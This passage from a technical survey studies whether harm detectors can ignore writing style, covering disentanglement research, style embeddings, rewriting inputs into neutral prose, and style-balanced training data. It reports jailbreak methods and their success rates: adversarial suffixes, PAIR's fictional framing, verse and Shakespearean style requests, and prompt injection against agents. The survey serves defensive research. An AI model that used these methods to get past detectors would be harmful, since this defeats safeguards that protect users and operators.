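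*Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, Mou and colleagues, 2018) encodes each sentence as two vectors, with 8 numbers for style, which again means sentiment, and 128 for content. Training aims for a style vector from which a classifier can predict the sentiment, and a content vector from which another classifier cannot. Two more classifiers are used to make the sentence's content words predictable from the content vector but not from the style vector. To rewrite a sentence, the system keeps its content vector and replaces its style vector with the average style vector of sentences with the desired sentiment.

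John and colleagues then measured how well classifiers could predict sentiment from each vector. The ranges cover two versions of the system.

| What the classifier sees | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the commoner label) | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Content vector | 65.8–69.7% | 67.5–69.3% |
| Style vector | 97.4% | 81.0–82.1% |

They concluded that the content vector holds no style information. The Amazon results contradict this, because a classifier given only the content vector beats guessing by at least 16 points. The test also covered only sentiment, so it doesn't show how much content remained in the style vector. Some rewrites clearly lost content. For example, a complaint about a bed of lettuce and spinach with Italian meats and cheeses became praise for "a huge assortment of flavors and italian food".

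### Why the split was neither achieved nor needed

Both systems train the encoder against an adversary, a classifier trained to recover the information the encoder should hide. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested whether this removes the information in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*. They trained encoders to hide sentiment, gradually increasing the weight on defeating the adversary. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, of the same design as the adversary, on its vectors.

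| Weight on defeating the adversary | Adversary's accuracy during training | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary, but most of the information about sentiment was still there. A classifier that finds an attribute proves it is present, but one that fails may just be too weak. So if a classifier can't find style in a guard model's activations after adversarial removal, the style may still be there.

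Subramanian and colleagues built a system without an adversary. It learns by back-translation:

1. The system rewrites a positive review as a negative one.
2. It rewrites the negative version as a positive one.
3. Training rewards it for getting back to the original review.

Back-translation trains the system to recover the original sentence from its own rewrite, which it can do only if the rewrite kept the content. The vector may still carry the old sentiment, because the generator learns to overwrite it. Crowd workers preferred this system's output to that of *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* in 54.4% of comparisons, and preferred the older system's in 20.8%. Removing back-translation lowered the share of rewrites with the intended sentiment from 80% to 69%. Adding an adversary lowered it to 78% and did not bring the rewrites closer to human ones.

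Other researchers also gave up on separating style from content. According to Troiano and colleagues, some argued that separation was both difficult and unnecessary because the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

A harm detector can be invariant to style even if its representations mix style with content, as long as it gives style no weight. But a developer who trains a harm classifier on a vector labelled "content" can't assume that the classifier has no access to style.

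### What language models changed

Researchers now commonly use large language models for style transfer, describing the desired style in a prompt instead of building a content vector. A model's ability to rewrite well doesn't show that it stores style and content separately, since the system by Subramanian and colleagues rewrote well from vectors that mixed the two.

Language models can also write pairs of texts with the same content in two styles, which early systems lacked. Matched pairs helped greatly in an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who replaced every word in a set of reviews with a code word and measured how closely several systems could recover the original text. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, their own system, which learned from unmatched coded and ordinary sentences, scored 57.4, while a translation system that learned from matched pairs scored 97.2.

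### Style embeddings that should ignore topic

A style embedding is a vector meant to be similar for texts written in a similar way, whatever they are about. A harm detector needs a representation that reflects content regardless of style, but style embeddings show how well training can separate the two.

LUAR, one of the models that rejected GPT-4o's imitations of real writers, is trained to place texts by the same author closer together, on the assumption that authors have lasting habits. But authors also return to the same subjects. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), training on a diverse set of authors encourages such a model to rely on style, but complete separation from topic may not be possible. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) reports that distances between authors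 in a version of LUAR correlated with differences in topic, though more strongly with differences in style.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to stop topic from helping. Each of their training examples has three Reddit posts: an anchor a, a positive p by the same author and a negative n by someone else. Training minimises

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

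where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m. If the negative comes from an unrelated discussion, the model can achieve this by recognising the topic. Wegmann and colleagues therefore took the negative from the same conversation as the anchor.

Given an anchor post, each model had to pick which of two other posts was by the same author. A model trained with random negatives was right 77% of the time when the wrong post was also random, but only 59% when it came from the same conversation. The model trained on same-conversation negatives scored 70% and 68% on these two tests, so it relied much less on topic. Some content clues remain even within a conversation. For example, if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors.

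Wegmann and colleagues also designed a harder test, STEL-or-Content, in which style competes with content. For example, given the anchor "cant get this window open, its painted shut", the model has to choose between "dunno where my keys went", which has the same style, and "I am unable to open this window, as it has been painted shut", which has the same content. The same-style sentence is correct, and guessing would be right half the time. RoBERTa, a small language model, chose correctly 5% of the time before any style training. Training raised this to 24% with random negatives and 42% with same-conversation negatives, so even the best model chose the same-content sentence more often than the same-style one.

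In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled content more tightly. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as contractions, the active voice and a formal tone. One sentence in each pair has the feature, and the other is a near-paraphrase without it. In each training example, the anchor and the positive sentence share a feature but differ in topic. In half of the examples, the negative sentence is a paraphrase of the anchor. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

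The table shows how often each model chose style over content, averaged over five features.

| Model | Chose style over content |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without style training | 5% |
| LUAR | 3% |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 22% |
| StyleDistance, trained on Reddit posts and GPT-4 pairs | 29% |
| StyleDistance, trained on GPT-4 pairs only | 31% |

This average gives the five features equal weight. The earlier figure of 42% was higher because most of the test items behind it were about formality or complexity, the two features that model handled best. The main version of StyleDistance also did best on formality, at 72%, but scored between 12% and 25% on the other four.

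StyleDistance was less effective on features missing from its training. When Patel and colleagues left the five tested features out of the GPT-4 pairs, the average score of the version trained only on those pairs fell from 31% to 22%. Leaving out related features as well lowered it to 18%, which preserved about half of the original gain over untrained RoBERTa. The score for contractions fell from 22% to 0% when only the tested features were left out. A harm detector trained to ignore a list of styles might have similar trouble with styles that aren't on the list.

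The 40 features also include offensive language, politeness and sarcasm, which an abuse detector can't ignore.

STEL-or-Content measures whether style or content has more influence on the distances between embeddings, but not whether the embeddings still contain information about content. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, tested for such information with short reviews such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless." Half were about food and half about drink, and each kind was equally likely to be positive or negative. A classifier given only the StyleDistance embedding distinguished food from drink with 97% accuracy. With the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, accuracy was 96%. Both embeddings therefore retained information about the topic, though it may have been unusually easy to detect because the reviews were so short and uniform.

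### An experiment with Bible translations

A style classifier can rely on content because texts in different styles are often about different subjects. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) controlled how often style and subject coincided. They trained classifiers to name the English translation that a Bible passage came from. If the training data contained Genesis in only one translation and Matthew in only another, a classifier could succeed by recognising the book.

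They define the overlap in content between styles as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the passage and S is the style, here the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing any text, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the passage removes. At α = 0, the passage always gives away the translation. At α = 1, every passage appears in every translation, so knowing the passage doesn't help.

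For example, take two translations with 100 passages each. They share 40 passages, and each also has 60 that the other lacks.

1. Half of the 200 texts come from each translation, so H(S) is 1 bit.
2. The shared passages account for 80 of the 200 texts. For these, knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. For the other 120, it leaves none.
3. The average uncertainty left is 80/200 × 1 = 0.4 bits, so I(C; S) is 0.6 bits and α = 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4.

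In this design, α is simply the share of each translation's passages that all the translations have in common, however many translations there are.

The researchers divided the translations into passages of five verses and trained a larger version of RoBERTa at six levels of overlap. No test passage appeared in the training data. These are the results with two translations, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

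| Overlap in training | Tested at the same overlap | Tested at no overlap | Tested at full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained with no content overlap did best on test data that also had none, but it was barely better than guessing when it could no longer rely on content. A developer who tested only on matching data would therefore have chosen the classifier that had learned the least about style. The classifier trained with full overlap scored about 86% to 89% at every level of overlap in the test data. Training with an overlap of 0.8 worked just as well on the full-overlap test, so a few unmatched passages did little harm.

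The accuracy of the classifier trained with no overlap fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. That is still above the 20% expected from guessing among five translations, so it had learned some style along with the shortcut. The classifier trained with full overlap scored between 76% and 81%.

Content helped even though every test passage was new, probably because the researchers assigned the unshared passages in order, which would give each translation its own stretch of the Bible with its own names and subjects. If they had assigned those passages at random, α would still have been 0, but the subject would have been a much weaker clue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that α counts only exact matches between passages, not similarities between different ones. It therefore measures how much content the styles share, but not how useful the remaining differences are as a shortcut.

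They also measured how much content each trained classifier kept in its representation. They froze the classifier and trained a linear probe to match each passage with its counterpart in another translation. The probe found the right passage more than 70% of the time when the classifier had trained with no overlap, but less than 10% of the time when it had trained with full overlap. The change was gradual. After 20 rounds of training, the rate was below 20% for the full-overlap classifier and above 80% for the one with no overlap.

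So a network can discard much of its information about content without an adversary, because content doesn't help with its task. However, the probe could find only information that a linear method can extract, and a more flexible probe might have recovered more. Information about a passage's general subject may also remain even when the probe can't identify the exact passage. The study covers one kind of model and one kind of text, and it removed content from a style classifier, whereas harm detection requires removing style from a content classifier. The same measure could apply to harm labels, with style in place of the passage and harmfulness in place of the translation.

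### A style vector that mostly learned grammar

Wibisono and Wang trained their own pair of vectors, one for content and one for style. Together, the vectors had to reproduce a standard embedding of the text. Texts with the same content also had to get similar content vectors, and texts with the same style had to get similar style vectors. On the food and drink reviews, this worked almost perfectly. The style vector predicted sentiment, which they counted as style, 100% of the time and food or drink only 52%. The content vector predicted food or drink 100% of the time and sentiment 53%.

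The method did much worse on 20,000 real news headlines. For each one, a Llama model wrote a headline with the same content and another with the same style. For the same-style headline, the prompt asked the model to keep the grammatical skeleton but change the subject to universities. The resulting style vector mostly captured grammatical form. Combining the content of "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" with the style of a headline about cash aid in Togo produced "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City". This output copies the pattern of an opening place name and colon but loses the court ruling.

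The prompt largely explains this result because it defined "the same style" as the same grammar. The network learned what the examples had in common, which was narrower than what the researchers meant by style. A harm detector trained on pairs could have the same problem. If all its verse examples rhyme, it may learn to ignore rhyme but still react to unrhymed verse.

### What theory says can be separated

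Unlabelled text alone can't guarantee that a model will separate style from content. Suppose that content is a single number c and style a single number s, drawn independently from the same bell curve with mean 0. Now define two new numbers:

c′ = (c + s)/√2 and s′ = (c − s)/√2

Suppose a model treats each text as produced from two independent variables, content (c) and style (s), that follow the same bell curve. These can be combined into two new variables, c′ and s′, that each mix style with content but are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both pairs can produce the same collection of texts, so even unlimited data could not show which pair is right.

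Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that there are infinitely many ways to completely mix any two or more independent, continuous factors without changing the distribution of the data. A method can therefore find the right factors only with labels or with assumptions that suit the data.

The proof doesn't rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that real data may have a structure that leads some methods to the right answer. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, none of the six methods they used was reliable. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not tell without labels which models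 had separated the factors well. A language model might separate style from content after reading only raw text, but a developer would need labelled examples to check.

Pairs of examples that differ only in style can provide the missing information. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that such pairs are enough to recover the content under certain conditions. The recovered vector contains all of the content and none of the style, although it may encode the content in an unfamiliar way. The proof doesn't guarantee a separate style vector, but a harm detector doesn't need one.

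One version of the training gives similar vectors to the two members of each pair, which share content but differ in style, and spreads the vectors of different examples apart. The model drops style because keeping any of it would make the vectors within a pair differ, and it keeps all of the content because it needs it to spread the examples as widely as possible. The proof that this separates style from content requires five conditions, and rewritten text does not fully meet any of them.

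| Condition | Does rewritten text meet it? |
|---|---|
| Content is exactly the same in both versions. | Often not. Rewriters soften words and drop details. |
| Every aspect of style changes in at least some pairs. | Only for the styles that the developer included. |
| Content and style vary continuously. | Doubtful. Text consists of separate words, and many choices, such as whether to use a contraction, are all or nothing. |
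| Each text comes from only one combination of content and style. | Not always. The same words can be a threat or a joke. |
| Content may influence style, but style doesn't influence content. | Mostly, for plain requests. A poet may change what a line says to make it rhyme. |

The continuity condition may be the least serious, because von Kügelgen and colleagues expect, but did not prove, that their results hold more broadly. They tested the theory on simulated data and computer-generated images, not on text.

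Other proofs use different assumptions. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) uses text from several domains, such as restaurant and film reviews, and doesn't need pairs. It allows content to influence style differently in each domain. Wibisono and Wang proved that their method separates style and content exactly if it meets all three of its training goals perfectly. Their proof also requires style and content to be independent, which would not hold if people with harmful requests chose verse because it gets past detectors.

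For harm detection, the most important requirement is that content stays exactly the same within each pair. The training treats whatever changes within a pair as style and whatever stays the same as content. If a rewriter often drops the quantity from a dangerous request, the model learns to treat quantities as style and stops representing them, even though the quantity may be what made the request dangerous. If no pair changes the dialect, the model treats dialect as content, and a detector built on its vectors can still use dialect as a shortcut. A developer can reduce both problems by discarding pairs that lost a harmful detail and adding pairs that vary each style the detector should ignore.

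## Rewriting inputs in a neutral style before judging them

Authorship obfuscation can also work on the defender's side. The company that runs a harm detector rewrites every incoming text in one plain style, so that the detector never meets verse, dialect or legal phrasing. Take this harmless couplet:

"My clever landlord painted shut my pane; / what tool will let me breathe the air again?"

A good rewriter would turn it into "My landlord painted my window shut. What tool will open it?" The whole process has four steps:

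1. The user sends the couplet.
2. A language model, the rewriter, receives it with an instruction to keep every fact and request but use plain prose.
3. The detector scores the plain version.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the chat model answers. The developer can show it either the plain version or the original couplet.

Rewriting a request takes longer than judging it, because a guard model needs to write only one token for a verdict, while the rewriter has to write out the whole request again. At 100 tokens a second, that takes two seconds for a request of 200 tokens and more than eight minutes for a document of 50,000. Rewriting also removes a probe's main advantage, which is that it needs little compute.

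### Style Pooling

*Style Pooling* (Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) presents an early system of this kind, meant to make classifiers fairer. Employers and software that screens job applications can infer an applicant's age or gender from the writing, which can bias their decisions. The system rewrites texts from different groups in a shared central style.

It treats each text x as a restyled version of a hidden neutral text y, and training maximises

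(how well x can be recovered from y) − (how far y strays from the neutral style).

The first term protects the content, because the system can't recover a sentence whose content it has thrown away. The second needs a definition of "neutral". Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained one language model on each of M groups and averaged the probabilities that these models give to a sentence:

p(y) = ( p₁(y) + … + p_M(y) ) / M

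They call this the intersection of the styles. A variant called the union uses the lowest of the models' probabilities for each token, and in practice mixes the groups' quirks. To compare the two, they split Yelp reviews into three groups and misspelled a different set of five common words in each. The intersection corrected 99.2% of the misspellings, while the union corrected 45.2% and also spread misspellings to the other groups.

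The system chose the correct spellings because two of the three groups always used them. A neutral style defined this way is the majority's style, and Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick warn that such systems could erase the styles of marginalised communities.

The intersection can also penalise words that one group uses much more than another. Each word gets the score

s = (highest frequency − lowest frequency) / highest frequency,

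so a word that makes up 0.2% of teenagers' words and 0.05% of adults' scores 0.75. The higher the score, the less likely the system is to use the word.

In the main test, a classifier had to tell students from arts workers by their blogs. Some of the bloggers were teenagers and others were adults. In the most unbalanced version, 95% of the students were teenagers and 95% of the arts workers were adults, so the classifier could guess occupation from age. It learned from the original blogs and then classified rewritten ones. The gap in the table is the share of teenage students it correctly identified as students minus the same share for adult students.

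| Version of the blogs | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 54 points |
| Intersection | 74.8% | 23 points |
| Intersection with a strong word penalty | 69.7% | 21 points |
| Union | 73.2% | 51 points |
| A4NT, an older obfuscator | 59.4% | 29 points |

Here the intersection more than halved the gap without reducing accuracy. It helped less reliably when the imbalance was milder. When 80% of the students were teenagers, the gap stayed at 35 points until the researchers added the word penalty, which reduced it to 18.

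The rewrites barely hid the bloggers' ages. A classifier trained to guess the age group, where chance is 50%, was right 64.7% of the time on the original blogs and 59.8% to 64.2% on the intersection's rewrites. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect the classifier relied on content. This is encouraging for harm detection, because it suggests a rewriter could make a detector treat dialects more equally without hiding every trace of them. But the rewrites also lost some content. For example, "Grr now i get cold quicker" became "hmmm now i get cold", dropping the comparison.

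### Paraphrasing and smoothing as defences

Paraphrasing became a defence for chat models in response to an attack that has little to do with style. An automated search finds a string of nonsense that makes a model answer a harmful request when the string follows it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before the target model saw it, in the hope that the paraphrase would not reproduce the nonsense. These are the attack success rates for three small open models:

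| Model | Request with nonsense | Same request, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco behaved almost exactly as they did on plain requests. Paraphrasing did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request anyway. A neutral rewrite can't make a detector better than it already is on neutral prose.

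The defence also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10% to 15%. One likely reason is that ChatGPT occasionally answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. An attacker who knows the paraphraser's internals can also bypass the defence. Jain and colleagues found an input that made a different paraphrasing model output a ten-token attack string exactly.

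*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called semantic smoothing, in which a language model rewrites the prompt several times instead of once, for example by summarising it or correcting its spelling. The chat model replies to every rewrite, and a judge marks each reply as an answer or a refusal. The system then returns a random reply from the larger group. With ten rewrites, one prompt requires ten rewriting steps, ten full replies and ten judgements.

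The table shows how some of these rewrites performed on Vicuna. The attack, PAIR, uses a language model to rephrase a harmful request until it works, often by placing it in a fictional scene. The last column is Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions in harmless prompts.

| Rewrite | PAIR's success rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.8% |
| Correct the spelling | 52% | 42.9% |
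| Paraphrase | 40% | 40.7% |
| Summarise | 28% | 29.1% |
| A trained network picks the rewrites | 20% | 44.2% |

Summarising gave the best protection of any single rewrite, probably because it can delete the fictional scene, but it also deleted details that harmless users needed. The network avoided this problem by mostly choosing heavy rewrites for attacks and light ones for ordinary prompts. It has to distinguish the two before rewriting them, so it is itself a kind of harm detector and may be sensitive to style. Its protection was also weaker when PAIR targeted the defended model directly. PAIR then succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% with no defence.

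A paraphraser can even add a style that wasn't in the original. Ji and colleagues examined 100 paraphrases of requests that contained nonsense strings. The paraphraser removed the string in only 17. In most of the others, it turned the string into an intelligible instruction, such as to finish on a cheerful note or to reply with a poem in the style of Milton.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Say It Differently* (2025) found that having GPT-4.1 rephrase emotionally worded requests in a neutral tone lowered attack success. The fullest recent test is by Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*. Their system looks for the request behind a role-play, a fictional setting or a claim about research:

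1. A DeepSeek model writes five versions that state the user's aim directly.
2. Four small language models score the original and the five versions from 0 to 10 for risk, and the system averages the four scores for each text.
3. If any of the six texts averages 6 or more, the system blocks the request. If all six are below 3, the original goes through unchanged.
4. In between, the system adds a safety warning. If the rewrites look riskier on average than the original, the chat model receives the riskiest rewrite. Otherwise it receives the original.

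Against three attacks, this system stopped an average of 91.4% of harmful requests to a Llama model without safety training and 100% of those to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the rewrites, the averages fell to 50.7% and 64.5%. The full system refused 8% and 12% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Each request needs five rewrites and 24 risk scores, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge takes far more hardware than a single classifier.

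The rewrites clearly helped, but the change of style may not be the reason. The attacks hide requests in codes and nested stories, which is more than restyling, so the rewriter has to infer what the user wants. It may do this better than the four small scorers. Wang and colleagues did not test the rewriter as a judge, which would be a useful comparison.

Blocking a request when any version looks dangerous catches more harmful requests than a majority vote, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that each of five rewrites independently has a 40% chance of exposing a harmful request and a 5% chance of making a harmless one look harmful. A majority vote catches 32% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Blocking when any rewrite looks harmful catches 92% of the harmful requests but blocks 23% of the harmless ones. Rewrites by one model share its mistakes, so extra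 rewrites add less in practice than in this example.

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the false block rate fell from 24% with one rewrite to 8% with five, then rose to 12% with seven, even though by the logic above more rewrites should cause more false alarms. Adding a fifth scorer raised the rate from 8% to 32%. These uneven results suggest that the chosen settings may not do as well on other data.

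Rewriting helped less against attacks on AI agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that hide a command in a file or other material that an agent reads while it works. Rewriting that material as neutral facts lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 41.9%, but raised the rate for two of them. Telling the agents to ignore embedded commands lowered the average to 14.3%. A faithful rewrite may well preserve a hidden command, because the command is part of the material's content rather than its style.

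### What can go wrong with the couplet

The rewriter might answer the couplet with "Use a utility knife" instead of rewriting it, and the detector would then judge the answer rather than the request. The rewriter might also refuse. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to detoxify text, partly because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but some toxic texts still triggered refusals. If the detector receives only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", it will probably classify that as safe, and a chat model that sees the original may then answer a harmful request. A developer can treat refusals as alarms, but whether the rewriter refuses can also depend on style.

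Even a fluent rewrite can remove details needed to judge harm. "What tool opens a sealed window?" omits the couplet's mention of whose window it is, so a harmless question looks more like one from a burglar. The same omission could hide a real problem if the couplet were about a neighbour's window, because the rewrite would remove the only warning sign, the word "neighbour's".

Some systems remove warning signs on purpose. The one in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) finds the words that made a detector flag an image prompt and deletes or replaces them, for example changing "naked" to "clothed". Depending on the method, the detector then accepted between 65% and 85% of the prompts. Such rewriting can be sensible after detection, but doing it first would defeat the detector. Prompts rewritten with the gentlest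 method still had an average similarity of 0.82 out of 1 to the originals, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that a rewriter kept the harmful part.

The plain version of the couplet also leaves out the sarcastic "clever". Losing the sarcasm hardly matters in a question about a window, but the harm in abuse can lie in the tone. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each, without asking for a softer tone. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Linguists who rated a sample found that 51.6% of the taboo sentences had become merely informal and 58.9% of the derogatory ones had become informal or polite. An abuse detector that saw only the paraphrases would miss much of the abuse.

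An automatic check might not reveal the loss. Ferrara and colleagues had six open language models rate the same sentences, and several usually gave a paraphrase the same rating as the original. None of the six agreed with the linguists on more than 52% of sentences.

The person who wrote the couplet may also have wanted a reply in verse, but the plain version gives a chat model no sign of that. Even small edits can garble a request. One of Ji and colleagues' rewrites put verbs in the past tense, so a request to write a film review began "Wrote a detailed review". In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), GPT-3.5 made blunt sentences from peer reviews less toxic. It turned "I find this assumption absurd" into a respectful disagreement, but it changed the meaning of some other criticisms.

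A developer can avoid altering users' words by giving the rewrite to the detector and the original to the chat model. This works only with a separate detector. The defences by Jain et al. and Ji et al. rely on the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests, so the chat model has to see the rewrite.

The detector can also score both versions, in case the rewriter dropped something, but this brings back the false alarms. Suppose the couplet scores 0.57 and its plain version 0.04, with a threshold of 0.5. A system that blocks when either score exceeds the threshold blocks the couplet. A system that scores only the plain version lets the couplet through, but it would also let through a harmful request if the rewriter had removed the warning sign.

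## Adding restyled examples to the training data

The developer restyles the training examples once and adds the copies to the training data, each with its original's label. The detector can then classify each request as the user wrote it, so requests don't need to be rewritten first.

### Why both classes need every style

Adding restyled examples is meant to stop a classifier from using style as a shortcut. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are blunt commands and 100 are polite questions, and 1,000 harmless requests with the reverse split. A classifier that used only style would be right 90% of the time, so training would do little to teach it about harm.

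The overlap measure from the experiment with Bible translations can put a number on this. Styles take the place of passages, and harm labels take the place of translations:

α = 1 − I(style; label) / H(label)

1. Half of the requests are harmful, so H(label), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the text, is 1 bit.
2. Commands are harmful 90% of the time and polite questions 10% of the time. In both cases, knowing the style leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.
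3. Knowing the style therefore removes 0.53 bits, and α = 1 − 0.53/1 = 0.47.

Suppose the developer also wants the detector to handle verse. The table compares two ways of adding verse to the training data, and each cell gives the numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| Training set | Commands | Polite questions | Verse | α | Accuracy from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 0 / 0 | 0.47 | 90% |
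| Adds verse copies of the harmful requests | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 1,000 / 0 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Has every request in all three styles | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1 | 50% |

Restyling only the harmful requests strengthens the shortcut, because all the verse in the training set is then harmful and the detector can learn to block every poem. It would score very well on a test of harmful verse, and only a test with harmless verse would show that it blocks that too. Putting every request in every style makes style useless as a clue to the label. The detector may still find another shortcut, such as alarming keywords, so a high α doesn't guarantee that it learns to recognise harm.

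### Phrases that become familiar from harmless requests

The opposite imbalance arises when a style appears mostly in harmless examples. To teach chat models to follow instructions, developers train them on large sets of mostly harmless requests, many of which contain phrases such as "create a list of". Xiao et al. (ICLR 2026) suspected that models learn to comply with such phrases whatever follows them.

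They took harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its core, using only words from the original. This would turn "Create a list of healthy snacks" into "healthy snacks". After discarding the 4% of requests that GPT-4o left unchanged, they had 2,134. They sent the full and reduced versions of each to 36 models from seven families and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

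In 32 of the 36 models, the full requests had a higher attack success rate than the reduced ones. The effect appeared on all seven benchmarks, and on two of them it affected 34 models. It was largest in Mistral's models and smallest in the Llama and Gemma families, where some models showed the reverse. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the effect.

However, the reduced versions also lost some content. One request for a dangerous substance no longer included a demand for detailed instructions, and a request for a hacking script no longer mentioned a script. A model may also reply vaguely to a bare phrase because the user's intent is unclear. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from content.

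A smaller experiment avoids most of this problem by adding phrases instead of removing them. Xiao et al. took 50 harmful aims and added a phrase asking for one of six styles. The table shows how much each phrase raised the attack success rate, averaged over the 36 models.

| Style requested | Rise in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 points |
| News story | 13.4 points |
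| Poem | 10.2 points |
| Legal document | 5.1 points |
| Code | 3.5 points |
| List | 1.5 points |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Asking for a legal document, for example, raised the rate in only 16 of them. The phrases also specify the style of the reply, while the request itself stays in plain prose, so the experiment is better evidence about requested formats than about requests written in verse or dialect.

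Xiao et al. found two signs that training data contributes to the effect. They searched the public instruction data behind OLMo, a family of open models, for pairs of neighbouring words from the style phrases. Phrases that led models to answer harmful requests shared more word pairs with that data than phrases that didn't. Models that attended more to the style phrase than to the harmful core of the request also tended to show larger effects (rank correlation 0.46). Because these are only correlations, they then changed the training data.

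One study fine-tuned (further trained) the finished Llama 3.1 8B model on 1,000 harmless instructions. In one version every instruction asked for a list, in another every instruction asked for a poem, and a third kept the original varied phrasing. All three versions made the model less safe, but the attack success rate rose most sharply when harmful requests used the style from training. Training on lists also weakened safety in other styles, while varied phrasing reduced safety the least. Mixing in instructions without a style phrase largely removed the sharp rise.

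After training on instructions that began "Create a list to", the model also became more likely to answer harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, so it had learned more than the exact phrase. The increase was much smaller for harmful requests that shared the opening wording but didn't ask for a list.

### Fifty refusals in the matching style

If all the requests for lists in a training set are harmless, the obvious remedy is to add some harmful ones, each answered with a refusal. Xiao et al. call this method SafeStyle. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and added 50 refusals in the same style. Adding more refusals made the model even safer, but it improved less at the style.

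They compared SafeStyle with five other defences:

- Ordinary refusals uses the same kind of safety examples in their original, varied wording.
- Paraphrased refusals rewrites the safety examples to resemble the fine-tuning data.
- Safety prompt adds a written safety instruction when the model is in use.
- Frozen layers leaves the layers most involved in safety unchanged during training.
- Limited updates restricts how much training can change the first few tokens of a reply.

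The table shows how many percentage points Llama's attack success rate rose or fell after fine-tuning, for harmful requests in the trained style.

| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Ordinary refusals | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Paraphrased refusals | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 |
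| Safety prompt | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 |
| Frozen layers | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 |
| Limited updates | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |

Ordinary refusals were nearly enough for lists and code, but not for poems or legal documents. Limiting updates also kept Llama about as safe as before, but the model learned some styles less well. For example, its win rate against GPT-4o on harmless requests for lists rose by 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 points when trained with SafeStyle. Across all three models, SafeStyle was the safest in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and style.

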